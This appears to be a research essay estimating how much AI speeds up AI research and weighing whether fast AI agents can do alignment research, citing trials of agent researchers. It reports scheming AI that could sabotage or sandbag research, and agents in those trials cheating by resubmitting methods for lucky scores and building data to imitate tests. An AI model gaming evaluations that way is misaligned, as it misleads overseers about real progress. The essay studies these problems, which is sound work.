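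### From a doubling to ten days per day

If AI doubles the pace of progress, it must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates this speedup in three steps.

The first step separates software from training compute, which kept growing at its usual rate. For the overall pace of progress to double, software's pace has to triple if software supplied half of earlier progress, or rise 2.5-fold if it supplied two thirds. To allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share in it, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

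Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments are equally important, so the pace of software progress grows with the square root of labour. Progressing two to three times as fast would then require 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. If research input once had to double every year to keep progress steady, it would have to grow 5.7-fold a year to sustain progress 2.5 times as fast. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about ten times the labour, but calls it very uncertain.

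In Cotra's picture, a tenfold gain in labour here is equivalent to every researcher doing everything ten times faster. This differs from having a team ten times as large, which would lose much of its effort to coordination. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same gain by hiring any number of people.

The answer depends heavily on the weight given to compute. The next table repeats the second step with other weights, before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find.

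| Weight of compute | Labour needed for 2 times the software pace | For 2.5 times | For 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 70% | 10 | 21 | 39 |

The tenfold figure isn't evidence of how much thinking faster helps, because Cotra gets it by assuming how much labour helps. Such evidence would require an independent measure of labour. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This fits Cotra's estimate, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

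Thomas Kwa of METR looks at how much code Anthropic produces. If researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and that work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could at most double code output. A larger increase would suggest that AI has sped up the other work too, or that much of the extra code has little value. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

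OpenAI's data on its own research staff suggest a smaller gain. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) updated its figures on the tasks that researchers hand to agents. As EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports, the share that agents completed without help rose as follows:

| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
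| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the increase isn't purely a gain in ability.

If an agent saved a researcher all the time on tasks it completed and none on tasks it failed, a researcher whose work consisted of two-to-four-hour tasks would have been 1.3 times as fast with an agent in March and 1.9 times as fast in October. This estimate ignores the time spent checking results and the help agents give on tasks they can't finish alone.

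Success also varied by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. For someone who used to split their time equally between these two tasks, the same calculation gives a speedup of 2.1 times, and writing the serving code would take up 78% of the remaining time. OpenAI had warned in its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), that the tasks hardest to automate would become the important bottlenecks.

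By mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what they wrote, and people had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Use has grown since. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day at list prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000, about twice as much as in September.

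OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. If a team with agents and 60% of its people is as productive as the full team without agents, the agents multiply each person's labour by about 1.7. A researcher who believed agents multiplied labour by ten should have been willing to give up 90% of the headcount.

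The gap between 1.7 and 10 is hard to explain just by the question being hypothetical, or by the fact that researchers may not like the thought of losing colleagues. Under the research equation, 1.7 times the labour can't make software progress 2.5 times as fast, even if compute doesn't matter. Either Anthropic gets much more from AI than OpenAI does, or the survey greatly understates the benefit, or AI has contributed less to Anthropic's acceleration than METR thinks.

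### What ten times the speed would yield

The table compares the progress researchers make at normal speed with the progress they would make over the same calendar period if they and their experiments ran ten times faster.

| Progress grows with | Next year, 1 year of work already done | Next year, 10 years already done | Next 5 years, 10 years already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 times | 10 times | 10 times |
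| Square root of time | 5.6 times | 8.5 times | 6.4 times |
| Logarithm of time | 3.5 times | 7.3 times | 4.4 times |

Although AI research began decades ago, most of the effort is recent. If effort has doubled every year, all the work so far equals about a year and a half of work at the present pace. The results for a young field are therefore a better guide to AI than those for an old one, and the shape of the returns matters most in young fields.

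Even so, logarithmic returns would leave progress at least 3.5 times as fast in the first year, which is more than the 2 to 3 times that Cotra estimates for software. In Cotra's calculation, compute limits the speedup, because experiments don't get faster when researchers do. So diminishing returns to thought, often the main reason for doubting a fast takeoff, would on their own allow a large speedup, and slow experiments could limit it more.

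### The case for a slower takeoff

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI affects society. For instance, new drugs would still need clinical trials even if AI designed them in a day. Their argument is about what happens after capabilities improve, so it is compatible with a fast takeoff inside AI companies.

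Their objection about AI research bears more directly on takeoff. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers AI agents produced. METR's finding covers only well-specified tasks, and METR also reports that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. If humans still have to choose what to work on, doubling the pace again may be much harder than doubling it the first time.

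This argument is strongest against simple extrapolation. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive projection reaches superintelligence within a year. For that to happen, AI would have to get better at the parts of research that people still do, not just faster at the parts it already does well. But forecasters have also been too cautious. Mowshowitz writes that even Greenblatt, who made the slow-corporations argument for large gains from speed, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

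Trammell's limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once would greatly reduce the gains in Forethought's scenario, where the 900-fold increase comes from having 30 times as many copies, each thinking 30 times faster. But the limit doesn't affect speed. If labour and compute are equally important, faster thinking alone would still make software progress about 5.5 times as fast. Trammell's argument is thus a better reason to expect a smaller initial jump than to expect none.

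### A measurement for the next year

The most informative measurement would be how much the pace of progress rises when AI multiplies research labour again. Suppose that a tenfold gain in labour has made software progress 2.5 times as fast. This fits a world where progress grows with a fixed power of labour. It equally fits one where researchers used to spend a third of their time waiting for experiments that AI can't speed up. The two worlds come apart if the gain in labour grows from 10 to 100:

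| | Labour gain of 10 | Labour gain of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Software pace, fixed power of labour | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Software pace, a third of time spent waiting | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Total pace, fixed power of labour | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Total pace, a third of time spent waiting | 2.0 | 2.3 |

The totals assume that software supplied two thirds of earlier progress and that training compute keeps growing as before. METR's current uncertainty range, 1.3 to 3, is about as wide as the gap between 2.3 and 4.5, so METR could distinguish the two by repeating its assessment in late 2027 only if the benchmarks still had room for improvement. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines a threefold acceleration as two years in which effective compute grows as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. This definition is harder to dispute than a benchmark index, but it takes two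 years to apply.

The assessment would also need a better measure of labour than a poll. Anthropic could pick research tasks at random, have staff do some of them without AI, and compare the times. The tasks should include open-ended ones, such as choosing the next experiment, because Kapoor and colleagues expect the gains there to be small.

A disappointing pace could also mean that ideas had become harder to find. Anthropic could check this by randomly giving some teams more agents and others more compute, much as Cunningham and colleagues propose. If harder ideas were the cause, teams with more agents would still progress faster than the rest. If the teams were mostly waiting for experiments, more compute would speed them up but more agents would hardly help.

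## What the evidence implies for automated alignment research

In automated alignment research, AI systems work on making AI do what people intend. If AI capabilities start rising much faster, little calendar time will be left for this work, but fast AI systems might fit years of thought into a few months.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on its AIs alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and notes that such a system could also do alignment research. Whether its speed would give alignment research enough time depends on how much of the work is pure thought and whether anyone can tell if the results are right.

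### Soares's argument about serial time

Some researchers defend work that advances AI capabilities by saying that it advances alignment even more. Soares uses the imaginary project of 1,000 person-years to reject this defence in *a note about differential technological development*. Suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 26 years away and that the longest chunks of alignment work take 25 years. Research that brings AGI forward by two years leaves those chunks unfinished, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of work that people can divide up. More staff could have done that divisible work anyway, but they can't replace the two lost years.

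Many people can study the behaviour of existing models at the same time, but Soares expects theoretical work to be more serial, especially when it needs new concepts. He doubts that anyone could have found something like general relativity without years of concentrated thought. Sometimes a field may need a new generation of researchers, trained in a flawed theory but young enough to see past it. If alignment needs three such generations in succession, five years will hardly be enough.

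Fast AI researchers could supply some of the missing time. If they worked at ten times human speed in the last of the 24 remaining years, the period would contain 33 years of serial thought, enough for a 25-year chunk. Developers could also train a new model on the earlier results instead of waiting for students to grow up, though such a model might not find a new approach. But if AGI is one year away, a 25-year chunk requires AI researchers that work at 25 times human speed from the first day.

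A commenter on Soares's note describes a way to start earlier, which they call "alignment escape velocity". People would work out how to align somewhat more capable AI systems by using the ones they can already align, and repeat this at each level. Alignment methods would have to stay ahead of capabilities, so companies would probably have to agree not to build anything more powerful than they know how to align.

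Other commenters dispute the assumptions. One argues that people reason badly from first principles without feedback from experiments, so long periods of isolated thought may achieve little. Another points out that engineering is much easier to divide up than theory, as rapid technological progress in wartime suggests. Someone replying accepts that large teams could help once someone has worked out what solving alignment would involve, but says the field hasn't reached that stage.

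Another commenter asks whether capabilities research also has serial parts. If it does, a researcher who completes only the parallel parts hardly makes AGI arrive sooner, and Soares's objection applies mainly to people working on the serial parts.

### Which research people can check

Escape velocity depends on AIs whose research people can trust. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith calls this milestone an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith argues that building it is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence and probably much easier.

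He divides research by how people can check it. The easiest tasks to check have a score that should go up. Much of alignment research is like ordinary science, in which people run experiments and compare the results with predictions. He calls this empirical alignment research and is fairly optimistic about automating it, because people have a good record of judging normal science. Conceptual alignment research is harder to automate, because people check its arguments mainly by thinking about them. Experts disagree about which existing alignment research is any good.

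People also judge work by how it was produced. We usually have good reason to believe that a human colleague is trying to get the right answer. An AI may instead have learned to produce work that gets good ratings, or it may be scheming, which means secretly pursuing power. A scheming AI could sabotage its research or deliberately underperform.

An honest AI could still mislead people. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) points out that nobody can safely put an advanced AI in a position to cause serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers therefore have to study substitutes, such as its honesty in tests, and human judgement may be systematically wrong about whether success on them is enough. It may also be systematically wrong about which research directions deserve more resources.

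Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical work first. AI systems could then run many experiments on how to supervise AI, detect scheming and predict how training will affect behaviour in new situations. People would use the results to judge whether they can trust AI with conceptual work.

### Trials of AI alignment researchers

Anthropic has tested AI agents on empirical alignment research, with good results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a small version of the problem of supervising an AI smarter than its supervisor. The agents had to train a strong model to judge which of two chat replies was better, using only labels from a weaker model. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

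Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, after a total of 800 hours of work. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours in total, about a seventh as many as the agents. At $150 an hour, their time would cost about $17,000, close to the $18,000 spent on the agents. The comparison is uneven, though, because the agents could invent new methods as well.

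How the work was divided made a large difference. Nine agents given different starting directions improved faster and finished with a higher score than nine that chose their own. The second group soon concentrated on a few ideas.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks, but another worked only on mathematics. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied it badly, but they also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and data.

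*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a larger trial in which agents worked on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to requests designed to get around safety training. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find training methods that fixed the problem in a small model without making it less capable. Each method's score combined several tests and was zero if any test showed no improvement.

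The agents' best scores rose steadily on all ten problems, and the winning methods also helped on a test the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the best human idea. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while people closed 20%.

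The people could not test and improve their ideas, so these figures mostly measure the value of feedback. The agents also had about 150 attempts at each problem. If each score had a random error of two points, the best of 150 equally good methods would look about five points better than it was. This can't explain a lead of 65 points, but it could matter in closer comparisons.

Long runs clearly help when a computer can score the results, at least for a day or so. But training time would have limited the benefit of faster thinking. If the agents used all 48 hours, each method took an average of 1.6 agent-hours, including about half an hour of training. Unless the agents also trained more models at once, thinking ten times faster would have made the work about 2.6 times as fast, and infinitely fast thinking only 3.2 times.

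Longer runs also gave the agents more chances to cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and others built training data to imitate the tests. In the earlier trial, agents noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often correct, which let them score well without using the weak model's labels. Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

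### When nobody can score the work

Both trials relied on people to choose the problems and build the tests. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from finding ideas to designing such tests. Agents are much weaker at test design. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that agents still depend heavily on people when creating benchmarks, especially for ideas, and that they are not good enough at finding cheating in research. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

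Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results in the trial by Chen and colleagues. This suggests that people add little by proposing solutions to a problem that already has good tests, though they may still contribute a lot by deciding what to test.

For conceptual work, longer thought may produce more output without making it easier to find the good parts. Suppose a person takes 50 days to write a research paper and another person takes ten days to review it. A hundred AI researchers working ten times faster than people would write 20 papers a day, and reviewing them all at that rate would take 200 people.

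Using fewer reviewers and picking the most convincing papers could be worse than having fewer papers. Yano and colleagues showed that an imperfect judge's top choice can become less reliable as the number of candidates grows. Similarly, an AI that spends subjective years revising an argument until reviewers accept it may end up with an argument containing an error they can't see.

Mathematics avoids this problem because a computer can check a proof. Carlsmith is optimistic about alignment research that uses such formal methods. But a proof applies to a real AI only if its definitions and assumptions fit that AI, and people have to judge whether they do. According to one reply to Soares's note, no one can prove by deduction whether a system is aligned, though theorems may help explain how alignment works.

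Long conceptual thought may still be useful. AI systems have solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so they might also find alignment ideas that people have missed. Some of those ideas would lead to testable predictions. Claims about how a future superintelligence would behave are the hardest to check, because nobody can test them before building something dangerous.

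### The race with capabilities research

Faster thought helps alignment research only if it doesn't speed up the development of dangerous AI just as much. If, at human speed, alignment would take five more years of work and dangerous capabilities would take three, speeding up both equally would still leave alignment unfinished when dangerous capabilities arrive.

| Speed of alignment research | Speed of capabilities research | Alignment solved after | Dangerous capabilities after |
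|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60 months | 36 months |
| 10 | 10 | 6 months | 3.6 months |
| 10 | 2.5 | 6 months | 14.4 months |
| 2.5 | 10 | 24 months | 3.6 months |

If alignment and capabilities research speed up equally, alignment research will finish too late. To finish first, it has to speed up at least 1.7 times as much as capabilities research.

Faster thinking could speed up alignment research more or less than capabilities research. If capabilities researchers spend a third of their time waiting for experiments, thinking ten times faster makes them only 2.5 times as fast. Conceptual alignment work involves less waiting, so it could gain more, as in the third row.

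On the other hand, AI learns most easily from clear, quick scores. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) has greatly improved AI at programming and mathematics but is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm. A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that capabilities researchers have objective measures such as revenue and can recover from failure, while alignment researchers rely on human judgement and may not get a second chance. That could lead to the outcome in the fourth row.

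Carlsmith finds it somewhat reassuring that poor evaluation also slows capabilities research and other science, because this gives companies strong commercial reasons to improve evaluation. But the improvements could come too late, when little time is left for alignment or the AIs are more likely to scheme.

METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled applies to capabilities on well-specified tasks. A similar estimate for alignment would need an agreed measure of progress. The score on known failures would be easy to use but would leave out the conceptual work that people are most worried about.

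### What a six-week training delay buys

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Other research continued.

Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and found that it moved the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The table shows how much subjective time one researcher gets at different thinking speeds. The fastest speed roughly matches Cotra's estimate of how much AI has multiplied research labour at Anthropic.

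| | Human speed | 3 times faster | 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the six-week delay | 6 weeks | 18 weeks | 60 weeks |
| Extra time before dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | 6–9 days | 20–30 days |

The first row applies to work that must be finished before this model starts training, such as improving its training data. In the best case, six weeks at ten times the thinking speed gives a researcher more than a year of thought. If the work needs as much training time as the methods in Chen and colleagues' trial, those six weeks amount to only about 16 weeks.

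For the general problem of aligning much more capable AI, the second row is the better guide. Most of the six weeks would have passed before dangerous capabilities arrived anyway, so even at ten times human speed the delay adds less than a month of thought, which is little compared with Soares's 25-year chunks.

Problems with good tests don't require long delays or agents that think fast, because developers can add more agents. A team of five agents could complete ten 48-hour runs in 20 days, and ten such teams working in parallel could complete them in two. At the roughly $4 an hour per agent that Chen and colleagues give for model use, each run would cost about $960, plus the cost of chips. Conceptual work would benefit most from serial speed, but people are least able to judge its results.

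A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) notes that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That would affect the relative speed of the two directly, whereas a delay affects it only indirectly. Another commenter asks whether the pause delayed anything, since a company that had just finished pretraining some models might have planned to spend the next weeks on later training stages anyway.

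Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that adopting the 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, far more than the six-week training delay would. In four weeks, an AI thinking at ten times human speed could do as much thinking as a human does in 40 weeks.

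Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to calculate how long the waiting period would delay superintelligence. They note that Amodei had earlier hoped to gain an extra year or two. The 126-day delay is much shorter than that, but a researcher working ten times faster than a person could do about three and a half years of thinking in that time.

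A waiting period has another advantage over a training delay. The restriction Amodei describes covers only capabilities work, so alignment researchers could use the new model immediately while capabilities researchers still relied on an older one. This could give alignment research the larger speedup it needs.

Lifland nevertheless thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably international agreement, even if AI speeds up safety research. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable. They disagree partly about how hard alignment is, and calculating subjective time can't resolve that disagreement.

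### A test of conceptual work

Researchers could test whether longer thought improves conceptual alignment research by having experts grade the results blind. They would give an AI a large set of open questions and have it write an essay on each after one hour, ten hours and a hundred hours of thought. All essays would have the same maximum length, so that experts couldn't guess from length which had taken longest. Experts would then compare pairs of essays on the same question.

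If experts preferred the essay with more thought behind it 60% of the time, about 200 comparisons would usually be enough to detect the preference. At four hours per comparison and $150 an hour, the grading would cost $120,000.

The researchers should also insert serious errors into some of the essays. If experts found the errors but didn't prefer the essays written with more thinking time, the extra time would be adding little. If they missed the errors, their preferences would be almost no evidence of quality, and better ways of checking would be more useful than faster thinkers.

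Even experts who catch inserted errors might prefer an essay because it is more persuasive. Some of the questions should therefore ask for untested predictions, such as whether a new training method will make a model more honest in unfamiliar situations. After the experts had chosen, the researchers would run the experiments to see whether the AI's predictions improved with more thought, and whether the experts had chosen the essays that turned out to be right.
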